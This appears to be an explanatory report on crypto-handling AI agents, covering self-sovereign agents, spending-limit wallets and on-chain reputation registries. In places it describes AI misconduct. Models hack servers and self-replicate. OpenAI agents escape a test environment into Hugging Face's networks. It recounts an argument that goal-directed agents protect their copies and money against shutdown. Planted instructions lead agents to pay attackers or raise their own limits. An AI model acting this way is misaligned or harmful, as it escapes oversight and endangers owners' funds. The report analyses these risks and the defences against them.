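The largest sums have come from strangers who wanted publicity for a memecoin and gave valuable tokens to agents, including Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde. Qu and colleagues point out that most existing crypto agents depend on issuing memecoins, which makes them vulnerable if a platform changes its policies. Trading has been an unreliable source of income for language models, and GPT-5 made only $218 in simulation by searching for flaws in smart contracts.

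### Keeping the money

An agent that supports itself also has to avoid losses like those of Lobstar Wilde and the Grok-linked wallet. If it works for the public, it must read messages from strangers, so it can't avoid manipulation by ignoring them. If it had a 5% chance each month of losing everything, its chance of getting through a year would be 54% (0.95^12). After such a loss, an agent with no human owner to refill its wallet might be unable to pay its next bill.

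Stablecoins add another weakness. An agent that keeps its savings in USDC could lose access to them if Circle froze its address.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* argues that anyone could revive a bankrupt agent by sending it funds. The agent's wallet remains on the blockchain and can receive them, but a payment alone doesn't keep the agent's software and memory stored or start them running again on a computer.

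### Hosting and access to a model

Every agent runs on computers that belong to someone. Qu and colleagues identify the host as the weak point at level 2, since a host can shut down an agent no matter how much money the agent has. Many hosting companies also check their customers' identities. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to copying themselves and staying active. The models could rent computers in the tests, but they struggled with identity checks.

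A host still needs a reason to cut off a customer. Marino and Juels warn that an agent that pays its bills and causes no obvious trouble may look like any other customer. Hosts are therefore most useful for stopping agents that somebody has already noticed.

The automaton, open-source software from the developer Sigil Wen's Conway project, is meant to earn money, pay for its own computing and edit its own code. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) describes the goal as an agent that earns enough to cover its own existence. The project's definition includes the line "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." But an automaton that uses the project's hosting service, Conway Cloud, depends on its creator's machines even if it pays its own bills. Wen announced that he had bought more servers for the service.

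Some projects run agents inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor meant to keep code and secrets from the machine's operator. The agent can generate its private key there, so neither the host nor the developer can copy it. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, uses this method for agents that issue tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes these agents as having "no human able to reach in and stop them".

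That description goes too far. A TEE can prevent the host from reading the agent's key or changing its code, but not from turning off the machine. The agents have also proved fragile. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study that documented some surviving under market pressure and others dying out.

The agent also needs a model. If the model is closed, the company that runs it can block the agent, and governments can restrict access too. The Remote Labor Index had tested Fable 5 on only 218 of 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. An agent that relied on Fable 5 for its income would have faced the same restriction.

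Open models avoid this problem. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* notes that some services already sell access to them for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. An agent could also rent a powerful processor and run an open model itself. It would still depend on a host, but no longer on a model company. At an assumed $2 an hour, the processor would cost $1,440 a month, twice the model cost in the budget.

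### Surviving the loss of a copy

The evidence has changed most for the condition that an agent can copy itself. Allen and colleagues wrote that models could already create working copies on the same machine, but that doing so on outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". They based the second statement on AISI's 2025 tests. AISI's later results, from the third quarter of 2025, showed models improving at several of the necessary skills, though only in controlled, simplified settings. *SOCK* (2025), another test of self-copying, found that models struggled to keep track of earlier information and to make decisions as a group.

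*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) makes part of the survey's conclusion out of date. It reports that several models broke into vulnerable test servers and installed working copies of themselves, which then did the same to other servers. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that runs on consumer hardware, did as well as GPT-5.4.

The researchers used test servers they knew were vulnerable, whereas many real servers have better security and people watching for intruders. The experiment also did not require the copies to earn money or stay active for months. It therefore shows that current models can spread to poorly protected computers, but not that they could sustain themselves there.

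Model size is another obstacle. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that current large models need so much computing power that they would be easy to detect if they spread secretly, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. The argument is convincing for the largest models but weaker for a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which doesn't need a data center.

Hintze tested a different kind of reproduction by asking nine flagship models to write a program that would train a new model to reproduce the same program. Five succeeded, and the new models produced working "offspring" in turn. But the original version had only about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and had learned nothing except its own code, so it could not do paid work. Passing on a large model's knowledge in this way would take billions of tokens and days of computing. Copying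 the model's file takes far less computing and preserves all its abilities and weaknesses.

Qu and colleagues give a simple condition for a group of copies to persist:

rate of starting new copies > rate at which people shut copies down

The budget shows how hard this is for an agent that covers its own costs. Suppose each copy has $100 left each month after expenses and needs $766, one month's expenses, to start another. It can then start a new copy about every eight months. If hosts shut copies down after six months on average, the group will shrink.

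Meeting the condition still would not guarantee survival, because the first few copies might all be unlucky. In a standard model where copies start and stop independently at random, a group that begins with one agent dies out with probability:

shutdown rate / copying rate

If copies start twice as fast as people shut them down, the group still has a 50% chance of dying out. That chance is higher if the copies share a weakness, such as relying on the same hosting company, model service or stablecoin, because they could all stop on the same day.

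This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that breaks into computers, because it pays no hosting bill. Security teams already deal with software that spreads this way, and the computers' owners have a reason to remove it. The calculation matters most for agents that behave well enough for hosts to tolerate them.

### Whether such agents are inevitable

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and will probably arrive soon. He discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and entered the networks of the AI company Hugging Face without anyone's approval. The models stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company could still have turned them off. Ball calls these agents rogue but not sovereign, and expects later ones to be both.

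Ball argues that an agent with a long-term goal may protect its money, computing power and copies because losing them would make the goal harder to reach, even if the agent isn't conscious and doesn't fear death. He also says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sovereign agents. If he is right about them, preventing accidental escapes will not be enough.

Qu and colleagues likewise argue that hosting companies and governments can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, and that even a few could do a lot of harm, as early malware did. They say a developer could profit by sharing one wallet with all the copies, or by having each copy keep a private wallet and send the developer some of its surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents, because developers can make money from them. The early versions would then be easier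 to control than the word "self-sovereign" suggests. With a shared wallet, the developer could withdraw the money to stop the copies from buying computing, and in both cases investigators could follow the payments to a person.

Ball thinks the only natural limit on how far agents can spread is the cost of computing. He expects competition for freelance jobs to push pay down until it barely covers an agent's costs, which could make crime more attractive. But agents that only break even can't afford to make copies, so the same competition would slow their spread. Ball accepts that there may be relatively few of these agents if working alone is not very profitable.

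He opposes a complete ban and compares it to the war on drugs. He argues that more self-sovereign agents would turn to crime if they could not earn money legally. Instead, he wants society to fight harmful agents and adapt to the rest. Agents would have permanent identifiers, and agents that broke the law would lose access to legitimate business and have their assets frozen. Self-sovereign agents would also face extra obstacles to buying property or operating machinery.

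The comparison with drugs has a weakness. Drug bans often fail because many people want drugs, whereas an agent's customers usually want a logo or some software and could buy it from a person or an ordinary AI service. A ban might therefore remove much of the agents' legal income with little inconvenience to customers. It would do less against agents that already get their money from crime or from supporters' gifts. Ball's alternative also works only if hosts, stablecoin issuers and other businesses can recognize an agent and check its record, and he says the systems for doing so are nowhere near ready.

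## Wallets that limit what an agent may spend

An owner can limit an agent's losses, even if its model remains easy to fool, by keeping the money in a wallet that rejects any payment outside preset rules. Allen and colleagues expect defenses built into models to prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access, and want more research on defenses in the surrounding system.

Consensys, the company behind MetaMask, made a similar case to NIST, the US standards agency, in March 2026. It argued that an agent with real authority can cause a loss without being hacked, just by making a mistake. It asked NIST to treat agents that hold unrestricted keys as a different risk from agents with limited permissions that the owner can revoke. Consensys makes wallets with such permissions, so it would benefit if NIST agreed.

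### Accounts that run their own checks

An ordinary Ethereum account applies one test to a payment, which is whether the signature matches the private key. A smart account is a contract, so its developer can add other tests. The main standard for these accounts is Ethereum's *ERC-4337*. A payment of 5 USDC from one works like this:

1. The agent's software writes and signs a request that names the account, the action and the maximum fee.
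2. A service called a bundler checks the request, packs it into an ordinary transaction with others, and submits it.
3. The transaction calls a shared contract, the EntryPoint, which passes the request to the agent's account for approval.
4. The account runs its own code. It might require two signatures, for example, or accept a particular key only until Friday.
5. If the account approves, the EntryPoint has it call the USDC contract, which moves the money.

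A smart account can read the recipient and the amount in the data field of a USDC transfer, so it can enforce a limit in dollars, which the default caps in ElizaOS's signing service don't do. Another contract can pay the gas, so the agent doesn't need to hold ether.

Owners of ordinary accounts can add rules without moving to a new address. EIP-7702, a change to Ethereum, lets the owner sign an authorization for the account to use a chosen contract's code. Nethereum's *EIP-7702* lists spending limits and session keys among the uses. But the original private key still works, and anyone who has it can send ordinary transactions that bypass the rules. The owner has to keep that key away from the agent and give the agent a more restricted one.

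### Session keys and delegated permissions

A session key is a key that can sign only certain transactions for a set period. A thief who steals one can sign only those transactions, and only until the key expires.

Ethereum's *ERC-7710* is a more general method for a smart account to delegate part of its authority to another account. Its intended users include AI agents. The owner signs once, and the agent can act repeatedly within the agreed terms.

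MetaMask's *Delegation* describes a process in which the owner writes and signs a delegation, such as permission to spend up to 100 USDC, and sends it to the agent. To make a payment, the agent submits the delegation and the proposed payment to a contract called the delegation manager. The manager checks the owner's signature and then runs a small contract for each restriction, such as one for the amount and another for the date. If every check passes, the manager has the owner's account make the payment. Some checks run after the payment, and if one of them fails, the whole transaction fails and the money stays in the owner's account.

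An agent can also pass on part of its authority, which is useful if it hires another agent. In MetaMask's example, Alice lets Bob spend 100 USDC and Bob lets Carol spend 50 of it. Carol's permission inherits every restriction on Bob's, and Bob can add more but not remove any. MetaMask also supports "open" delegations that don't name who may use them, so anyone who gets hold of one can spend the money.

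*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) is a draft standard for how an app asks a wallet for such permissions. The wallet displays the request, and the user approves or rejects it. The user may also be able to change the amount if the app allows it. MetaMask says AI agents can also request permissions this way. MetaMask shows the user a readable summary, including the amount and how often the limit resets. Its browser extension won't sign ordinary delegations for apps, because they are hard to read and one without restrictions could expose the whole wallet.

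### Second signatures and separate owner keys

A multi-signature wallet pays only when enough keyholders sign. In a two-of-three arrangement, the agent could hold one key while the owner holds a second and stores a third as a backup. The agent could then propose payments but not complete them alone. Algithami reports growing interest in signing schemes that divide authority this way, because one stolen key is no longer enough to take the money.

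The second signer could be a person or a more trusted agent, as Marino and Juels suggest. Another agent would be faster than a person but might repeat the first agent's mistakes, as the AI reviewers did when they approved the fake bridge in *Proof-Gated Signing*.

On TON, a blockchain with close ties to the messaging app Telegram, the agent and the owner hold keys with different powers. According to TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, the agent creates an "operator" key and the owner sets up a separate wallet that accepts it. The owner can withdraw the money at any time, replace the operator key, or disable the agent by setting that key to zero. The agent never gets access to the owner's main wallet.

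The agent has complete control of its own wallet, though. TON acknowledges that the agent could spend the entire balance before the owner reacts, and tells owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose. The deposit is therefore the spending limit, and that limit fails if the balance grows unexpectedly, as Lobstar Wilde's did when strangers sent it tokens. TON describes the wallet as a developer preview and says nobody has audited its contracts.

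### Who enforces the limits in Coinbase's products

Coinbase sells several tools for agents. Depending on the tool, a smart contract, Coinbase or the user enforces the spending limits, which determines whom the owner has to trust.

Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* uses an on-chain contract to limit spending. The owner's smart account specifies a spender, a token, an amount and a period, and the contract won't release more than that amount in each period. The limit still applies if Coinbase's servers are down. But the owner can't set a maximum for a single payment or choose who receives the money. Coinbase's published code sends the tokens to the spender, which can then send them to anyone.

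Coinbase's *Policy Engine* can restrict where a wallet sends funds. It checks each request before the wallet signs and rejects any that no rule accepts. These checks run on Coinbase's servers, inside a trusted execution environment, so the owner depends on Coinbase to apply them correctly. Anyone with a suitable access key can change the rules, so if the owner stores that key where the agent can read it, the agent can change its own limits.

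Coinbase's Agentic Wallet lets an agent pay for x402 services without the user approving each purchase. In the wallet app, the user sets a maximum for each payment, such as 5 cents, and for each session, such as $5. Coinbase says agents can't change these limits. A session cap is weaker than a daily cap if restarting the agent begins a new session.

A newer product, Wallet MCP, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. Basis Desk's *Coinbase Launches Wallet MCP for AI Agent Payments* (2026) reports that the assistant can prepare a transfer or trade, but the user has to approve it in Coinbase Wallet. Base's *Approval Mode* describes the same method for the tools on Coinbase's blockchain, where the assistant returns a link for the user to open.

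| Limit | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per period (Spend Permissions) | A contract on the blockchain | Doesn't control whom the agent pays |
| Destination and value (Policy Engine) | Coinbase's servers | Someone with the right access key can change it |
| Maximum per payment and per session (Agentic Wallet) | The wallet product | Covers only payments made through that product |
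| Approval of each transaction (Wallet MCP) | The user | Fails if the user doesn't look closely |

In June 2026 Coinbase let customers connect agents to their exchange accounts for trading before it offered rules on trade size and total spending. Customers could confine an agent to a separate portfolio, and Coinbase said the other rules were coming "soon".

### AP2 mandates as evidence

A spending cap can block a payment, but it leaves little evidence of what the user wanted. Google designed AP2 to provide that evidence through "mandates", signed instructions that describe what an agent may do. CryptoSlate reports that a mandate can include a price ceiling, a time window and the permitted actions, so it can cover purchases made while the user is away. In April 2026 Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, to help make the protocol a common standard.

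Suppose a user signs a mandate that lets an agent buy one weather forecast every morning for a week, for at most 5 cents each. If the agent pays $5 for a forecast, anyone with the mandate can check the signature and see that the user didn't authorize that price. If the agent pays 4 cents, the user can't credibly deny having authorized the purchase. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has a similar purpose and links the user's authorization to a record of what the agent did.

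The wallet, the seller or a payment company has to compare the purchase with the mandate and refuse it if they don't match, because the mandate itself can't hold money or stop a payment. The signature proves only that somebody used the user's key, not that the user read the terms. Even with a genuine signature, a mandate to "buy whatever the project needs" would show almost nothing about which purchases the user approved.

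### One policy worked through

Suppose an owner lets an agent spend up to 5 USDC per payment and 50 USDC per day, with approved recipients only. The permission expires after seven days. The most the agent can lose is:

7 days × 50 USDC = 350 USDC

That is 70 payments of 5 USDC. The calculation holds if the software enforces the rules correctly, the owner doesn't renew the permission, and no other permission covers the same money.

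The total also depends on how the wallet counts a day. In MetaMask's version, the allowance resets at fixed intervals, so an agent could spend 50 USDC just before a reset and another 50 just after it. If the allowance resets at midnight but the permission runs from noon to noon, a seven-day permission overlaps eight periods and the maximum rises to 400 USDC. The owner can avoid the extra period by starting the first one when the permission begins. Circle limits spending on its agent wallets over a rolling window, which also prevents an agent from spending two days' allowance around midnight.

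The policy requires several rules in MetaMask's system. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* includes one that limits the daily total and another that limits how far the account's balance may fall in one transaction, which can serve as the 5 USDC cap. A third compares part of the transaction's data with a fixed value, so it can restrict payments to one seller. The simplest way to allow three sellers is to create three separate delegations. The owner would have to divide the 50 USDC daily limit among them, because allowing 50 USDC a day in each would triple the maximum loss to 1,050 USDC.

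Circle's product is closer to the policy as written. Owners can cap each payment, set daily, weekly and monthly limits, and list permitted recipients. But Circle's instructions include no expiry date, so the agent could lose 350 USDC every week until the owner noticed.

| What goes wrong | What the policy blocks | Most the agent could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send its whole balance to a stranger | The payment | 0 |
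| The agent gets stuck and keeps buying the same report | Purchases beyond 10 a day at 5 USDC | 350 USDC |
| A web page tells the agent to pay an attacker's address | The payment | 0 |
| A web page tells the agent to pay an approved seller for the attacker's benefit | Payments above the caps | 350 USDC |
| An approved seller takes the money and delivers nothing | Payments above the caps | 350 USDC |

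The policy stops large accidental errors better than small ones. An agent that misreads a price of 0.05 USDC as 5 USDC would pay 100 times too much, and the wallet would allow it. An agent stuck in a loop could also buy 1,000 forecasts a day at the correct price. The owner could add a lower price ceiling for forecasts, but setting one for every purchase would require knowing the normal price of everything the agent buys.

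A list of approved recipients usually stops a planted instruction because the attacker's address isn't on it. It can still fail, depending on what the recipients offer. If one is a hosting company, the attacker could have the agent pay the attacker's own bill there. If one is a contract that exchanges tokens, the money might leave through it to any address. The list therefore protects best when each recipient sells something that only the agent's owner can use.

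A dishonest seller is the hardest case because every payment follows the rules. An agent that checks each delivery might stop after losing 5 USDC, but one that pays first and checks at the end of the week could lose all 350. x402 has no dispute process to recover the money. Smaller limits for new sellers would reduce the loss but create more work for the owner.

The policy's strength in all these cases is that it allows the agent to send only USDC. Lobstar Wilde lost a memecoin, AIXBT lost ether, and the wallet linked to Grok lost another token. A dollar cap on USDC would not have prevented these losses if the agents could still send other cryptocurrencies.

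### Circuit breakers

A cap limits the loss in advance, while a circuit breaker suspends the agent's permissions when it detects signs of trouble. Suppose an agent stuck in a loop pays an approved seller 5 USDC every minute. A daily cap of 50 USDC stops it after 10 payments, but it starts again the next day. A circuit breaker that trips after four payments in 10 minutes would stop it at 20 USDC and keep it stopped until the owner investigated, which could save 330 USDC over a week.

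The breaker would not stop a seller who knows the rule and takes 5 USDC every 2 hours and 24 minutes, which is slow enough to look normal but adds up to 50 USDC a day. A breaker sensitive enough to notice this would probably also interrupt honest work. False alarms can be expensive for a trading agent, which might be unable to close a losing position while suspended. An attacker could also trigger the breaker on purpose to keep the agent out of the market.

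A breaker stops payments sooner if it runs in the wallet or signing service, which can refuse the next payment at once. An outside monitor has to send a transaction that revokes the agent's permission, and the agent can keep spending until the network processes it.

Owners who hesitate to give a monitor power over their wallet can let it remove permissions but not spend. MetaMask has a rule that limits an app to canceling token allowances, which are standing permissions for others to take tokens from an account. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* suggests using this rule during an ongoing exploit, and its sample code makes the permission expire after a week. Someone who took over the monitor could disrupt the agent's work but could not use this permission to take the money.

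### Kill switches and reversible payments

Stopping an agent's wallet does not stop a contract the agent has already deployed. Marino and Juels therefore propose research on kill switches for such contracts. A developer could include a function that lets a chosen person pause the contract, so it stops taking money from new victims.

The developer has to include a kill switch before publishing the contract, and an agent planning a fraud has a strong incentive to leave it out. Kill switches are therefore more useful against accidents than against crime, unless the service that publishes contracts for the agent requires one. They also put honest users at risk, because anyone who holds or steals the key to the switch can freeze everyone's money. If the contract makes loans, pausing it could stop borrowers from repaying while their collateral loses value. Marino and Juels warn that blockchain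 users will resist such controls unless developers apply them narrowly.

They also propose reversible transactions. A contract could, for example, hold each payment for a day, during which the sender could cancel it or ask someone to settle a dispute. Such a hold could have saved most of the money in a mistaken transfer as large as Lobstar Wilde's.

For small purchases, holding payments so that the buyer can cancel them creates more problems than it solves. A buyer could receive a 5-cent forecast and then cancel the payment, so the seller would have to deliver without knowing whether it would be paid. Hiring someone to settle the dispute would cost far more than 5 cents. A wallet could send payments of up to 5 USDC immediately and hold larger ones for a day. Sellers of expensive goods would wait longer for their money, but they are better able to cope with the delay.

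### The cost of asking a person

Requiring a person to approve every payment would defeat the purpose of very small payments. CryptoSlate estimates that a wallet confirmation takes 5 to 15 seconds and counts 2.89 million x402 payments in May 2026. Approving them all would have taken:

2,890,000 × 5 seconds ≈ 4,000 hours

2,890,000 × 15 seconds ≈ 12,000 hours

CryptoSlate values people's time at $25 an hour, which makes those hours worth about $100,000 to $300,000. The payments totaled $1.19 million, so approval would have added 8% to 25% to their cost. CryptoSlate gives the average payment as 52 cents, although its totals work out to 41 cents. Approving a payment for a 5-cent forecast would cost between 3 and 10 cents, or up to twice the forecast's price. The hours are only illustrative, since many x402 payments come from ordinary scripts, and nobody would approve those one by one.

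One permission can replace thousands of approvals, since an agent under the policy above could buy 7,000 forecasts at 5 cents each before its authority ran out. An owner would need 10 to 29 hours to confirm all of them one by one, but could read the policy carefully in a few minutes.

Requiring the owner's approval makes more sense for rare, high-stakes decisions, such as adding a recipient or making a payment above the cap. It also works better when the wallet enforces it. A model can ignore an instruction to ask for confirmation, but a wallet that requires the owner's signature won't complete the transaction without it, whatever the model has read.

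The owner's attention is harder to secure. Five seconds is too short to compare a 40-character address with the correct one, let alone find out who owns it. People who see dozens of harmless requests a day are also likely to start approving them by habit. Marino and Juels want researchers to study how agents might deceive people into this rubber-stamp approval. An agent misled by a planted instruction may also describe a theft as a routine invoice without intending to deceive anyone, so the wallet should show the owner the actual recipient and amount instead of the agent's summary.

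Malicious apps can exploit the same inattention. Ethereum's *ERC-7715* warns that an app could pose as a legitimate one and trick users into granting broad permissions. Carelessly granting such permissions once could do more damage than carelessly approving hundreds of small payments.

### Badly chosen limits

Many limits fail because the owner misunderstands what they cover. MetaMask's "allowed targets" rule restricts which addresses an agent can call, and every USDC payment calls the USDC contract. An owner might reasonably list only the sellers' addresses, which would block all USDC payments. Adding the USDC contract to the list would allow payments to anyone. MetaMask recommends its data-matching rule only for simple, fixed-length values and calls it "tedious and error-prone" for others.

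x402 creates a similar trap, because the agent signs a message and never sends a transaction itself. Coinbase's policy system treats signing transactions and signing messages as separate operations, so a cap on transactions does not limit x402 payments. Its default of rejecting anything without a matching rule prevents an accidental gap, but an owner who then accepts all messages to get x402 working would remove the protection. Accepting requests to sign a bare hash is worse still. The hash could stand for a USDC payment of any size, and the policy has no way to read it.

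Rules can also conflict. Coinbase lets developers set policies for a whole project and for individual accounts. According to Coinbase, a project rule that accepts a payment overrides an account rule that rejects it, so an agent may still be able to pay an address that a developer has blocked on its account. Coinbase's documentation has also described conflicts within a policy in two different ways, with the first matching rule applying in one version and any matching rejection winning in the other. The safest course is to try a forbidden payment and check that it fails. On Circle's agent wallets, that test requires real money because spending policies don't work on test networks.

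Access to email is another weak point. Circle emails a code to confirm any change to a spending policy, and Coinbase's Agentic Wallet emails one for signing in. Many people also want their agents to read and answer email, and an agent with access to the same inbox could find the code. A planted instruction could then lead it to raise its own spending limit. An owner can prevent this by using a separate email account for the wallet that the agent can't read.

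### Flaws in the wallet's own code

Smart accounts protect against a bad decision by the model but add code that may have flaws. *ERC-7710* lists the risk that a contract will misinterpret a permission's terms, and recommends thorough audits. MetaMask says its delegation contracts have been comprehensively audited, while TON's have had no formal audit.

A flaw could affect many people at once, because thousands of accounts may run the same code and rely on the same EntryPoint. That makes these contracts attractive targets for the automated searches that already find flaws in smart contracts. Honest researchers also examine heavily used code, so a widely used and audited wallet is still a better choice than one a developer wrote for a single agent. An owner can limit the damage by keeping most of the money in a separate account. If the wallet contains only 350 USDC and has no access to anything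 else, the 350 USDC maximum holds even if the wallet's code fails completely.

### Evidence that limits reduce losses

No published study appears to compare the losses of agents with and without spending limits in real use. Allen and colleagues treat which defenses work as a research question, and Marino and Juels suggest investigating spending limits, multi-signature wallets and kill switches. Algithami's proposed tests would make products easier to compare.

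The main argument for spending caps is that they limit the most an agent can lose. If the code works, an agent with a 350 USDC limit can't lose 400. The effect of caps on average losses is less certain, because owners who trust a limit may supervise the agent less or run more agents. Ten agents with this limit could lose 3,500 USDC between them.

The *Proof-Gated Signing* and *LivePI* experiments provide some evidence for controls outside the model, but neither involved thieves who had studied the defenses and had real money to gain.

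The theft from the Grok-linked wallet is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Bankr's bot had blocked Grok, but a rewrite of the bot dropped the block, and the theft happened afterward. This is only one case, and the rule was a ban on a single account rather than a spending cap. But it shows that a simple rule outside the model could have prevented a six-figure theft, and that developers need to check that such rules survive software updates.

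Researchers could learn more from Spend Permissions, because the blockchain records the allowances and the spending. They could count how often agents reach their limits, and how often owners then raise the limit or revoke the permission. Measuring how limits affect losses would be harder, because careful owners are probably more likely to set low limits.

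## Registries and proofs of what an agent is running

A spending limit protects owners from their own agents, but someone who hires another person's agent risks hiring one that is fraudulent or bad at its job. The best-known attempt to reduce this risk is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed Ethereum standard for keeping public records on agents in three on-chain registries, for identity, reputation and validation. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026.

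### One agent from registration to rating

Suppose a developer offers an agent that trades cryptocurrency for clients. The developer first calls the Identity Registry, a smart contract that creates a unique, numbered token for the agent. The token links to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the web addresses where other software can reach it. The token's owner can edit the file or sell the token.

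A client finds the agent in the registry, looks at its file and past ratings, and hires it for a week. ERC-8004 doesn't handle the payment, which could go through x402. Afterward, the client submits a rating to the Reputation Registry. The rating consists of a number, optional tags for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence such as proof of payment. As Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and authorized operators but accepts them from anyone else, including people who never hired the agent.

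An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required the agent to authorize each reviewer in advance. That would have kept strangers from posting reviews, but a dishonest agent could have refused to authorize clients it planned to cheat. The contracts now in use don't have this requirement.

The Validation Registry is for recording independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job or check a cryptographic proof. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant suggested holding the client's payment in escrow until such a check succeeds. But Xiong and colleagues found no working version of this registry on the main networks by May 2026.

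### Empty registrations and suspicious reviews

By August 3, 2026, the registries held 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy*. Most of the identities were on BNB Smart Chain, which had 2% of the ratings. Base had 79% of the ratings but 11% of the identities.

Many of the identities have no working agent behind them. Xiong and colleagues examined three networks up to May 13, 2026:

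| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents, or 7%, had a valid file listing a service. Some of the others may be legitimate reservations for later use. But most developers who added a file after registering did so within a day, so entries still blank after that will probably stay blank. The two studies can't be combined to measure growth, because *The Web4 Agent Economy* has a lower total for Base in August than Xiong and colleagues found in May.

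Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same original source. Shared funding can have an innocent explanation, but the largest groups also went from agent to agent leaving the same scores and tags, which looks automated. At least 98.7% of ratings on each network came without proof of payment or a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of USDC transfer that x402 uses.

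A single rating can ruin a good record if software relies on the simple average, because the registry doesn't restrict ratings to a fixed scale. To move an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a target *t*, an attacker submits:

new rating = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If an agent has 100 ratings averaging 95, one rating of −9,500 brings its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still add many ratings that look ordinary. The median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90, which would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base. Software can be set to count only ratings from trusted reviewers, as the standard's designers intended, but someone first has to identify them.

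Ratings on Ethereum may carry some information. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that more active agents there tended to have higher adjusted reputations. The association doesn't show that the more active agents did better work, since busy developers may also put more effort into getting good reviews.

So far, there has been little money to gain from faking a reputation. Xiong and colleagues could trace the x402 income of some agents on Base, and the median agent in that group had received 70 cents.

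### What a genuine record can hide

A blockchain can prove that somebody made a claim at a certain time and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim was true. Allen and colleagues make this point about services that record whether a person or an AI produced an image. If the classifier is wrong, the blockchain preserves the error permanently. Similarly, a false rating in ERC-8004 stays on record even if its author revokes it, though the registry marks it as revoked.

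An agent can also keep a good record after its software changes. The identity token is transferable, so a fraudster could buy a well-reviewed agent and replace its software. Even without a sale, the owner could switch to a worse model. A developer pointed out in the discussion of *ERC-8004* that the agent's signature doesn't cover the language model it uses.

An agent with a bad record can start again under a new identity. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can keep working honestly or cheat once and restart. In simplified form, cheating pays if:

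gain from cheating > future income lost + cost of starting again

Suppose the trading agent's reputation brings in $500 a month more than a new identity would, and rebuilding that reputation takes six months. Abandoning it costs at most $3,000, plus a small registration fee. If clients have entrusted the agent with $10,000, its developer would gain more by stealing the money than by keeping the reputation. A better reputation raises the income at risk, but it also attracts more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that the agent would forfeit for misconduct. This makes cheating less attractive but honest work more expensive.

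Ratings come too late to protect an agent's first victims. An agent that takes every client's money on the same day can have a perfect record until then. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer can lose by relying on it, so the buyer still needs a separate spending limit.

Payment records are harder to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) scores new sellers by looking at where other customers of a buyer's existing sellers spend money. Suppose the buyer has paid a data service $10, and another customer has paid the same service $4 and a new seller $50. This connection gives the new seller a score of 4, the smallest of the three amounts. An attacker who controls both that customer and the new seller can move the $50 between its own wallets almost for free, but it has to pay the $4 to an honest seller.

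The researchers, who did the work at Circle, tested their ratings on 66 million x402 payments. Their most accurate version ranked the buyer's next new seller first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by popularity. Manipulating its ratings would cost about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent. This is a weak deterrent because the average buyer in the full dataset had spent only about $37. The test measured how well the ratings predicted purchases and did not check whether the sellers were any good.

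### Proving which code is running

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, can give a client evidence of what code an agent is running before the client hands over any money. It produces an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the running program. The client compares this hash with the hash of the code the developer has published. If they match and the hardware is sound, the agent is running that code.

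The attestation also needs to cover the model. If the agent runs an open model inside the TEE, the attestation can include the model's file. If it calls a closed model over the internet, the attestation may show only that the agent sent a request to a certain company.

Allen and colleagues list several things an attestation does not prove. The client still has to trust the hardware, and researchers keep finding side channels, which are indirect ways to extract secrets from a TEE. Information from a genuine source can still be harmful, such as a real social media post that contains an instruction planted for the agent to read.

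The machine's operator may also be able to interrupt the TEE and restart it from an earlier saved state, which erases the agent's recent memory. A trading agent might then repeat a purchase it had already made. Lobstar Wilde lost track of its holdings after an accidental crash, and an operator could use a rollback to cause a similar error deliberately. Defenses exist, such as recording the agent's latest state on a blockchain, but Allen and colleagues cite research showing that developers often implement them incorrectly.

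### Proving a result without revealing the inputs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For an AI model, the provider first publishes commitments, which work like sealed fingerprints, to the model's parameters *θ* and its input *x*. It then publishes the output *y* and a proof that:

y = f(θ, x)

Here *f* is the calculation the model performs. Anyone can check the proof without seeing *θ* or *x*, and a smart contract can check it before releasing a payment. A trading agent could thus prove that an order came from the strategy it had committed to, without publishing the strategy for others to trade against.

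A cryptographic proof of which model an agent is running doesn't require trust in a chip maker, but Allen and colleagues report that producing one takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model, and that long inputs are especially difficult. Most systems also simplify the model's numbers to make the proof practical, so the output may differ from the original model's.

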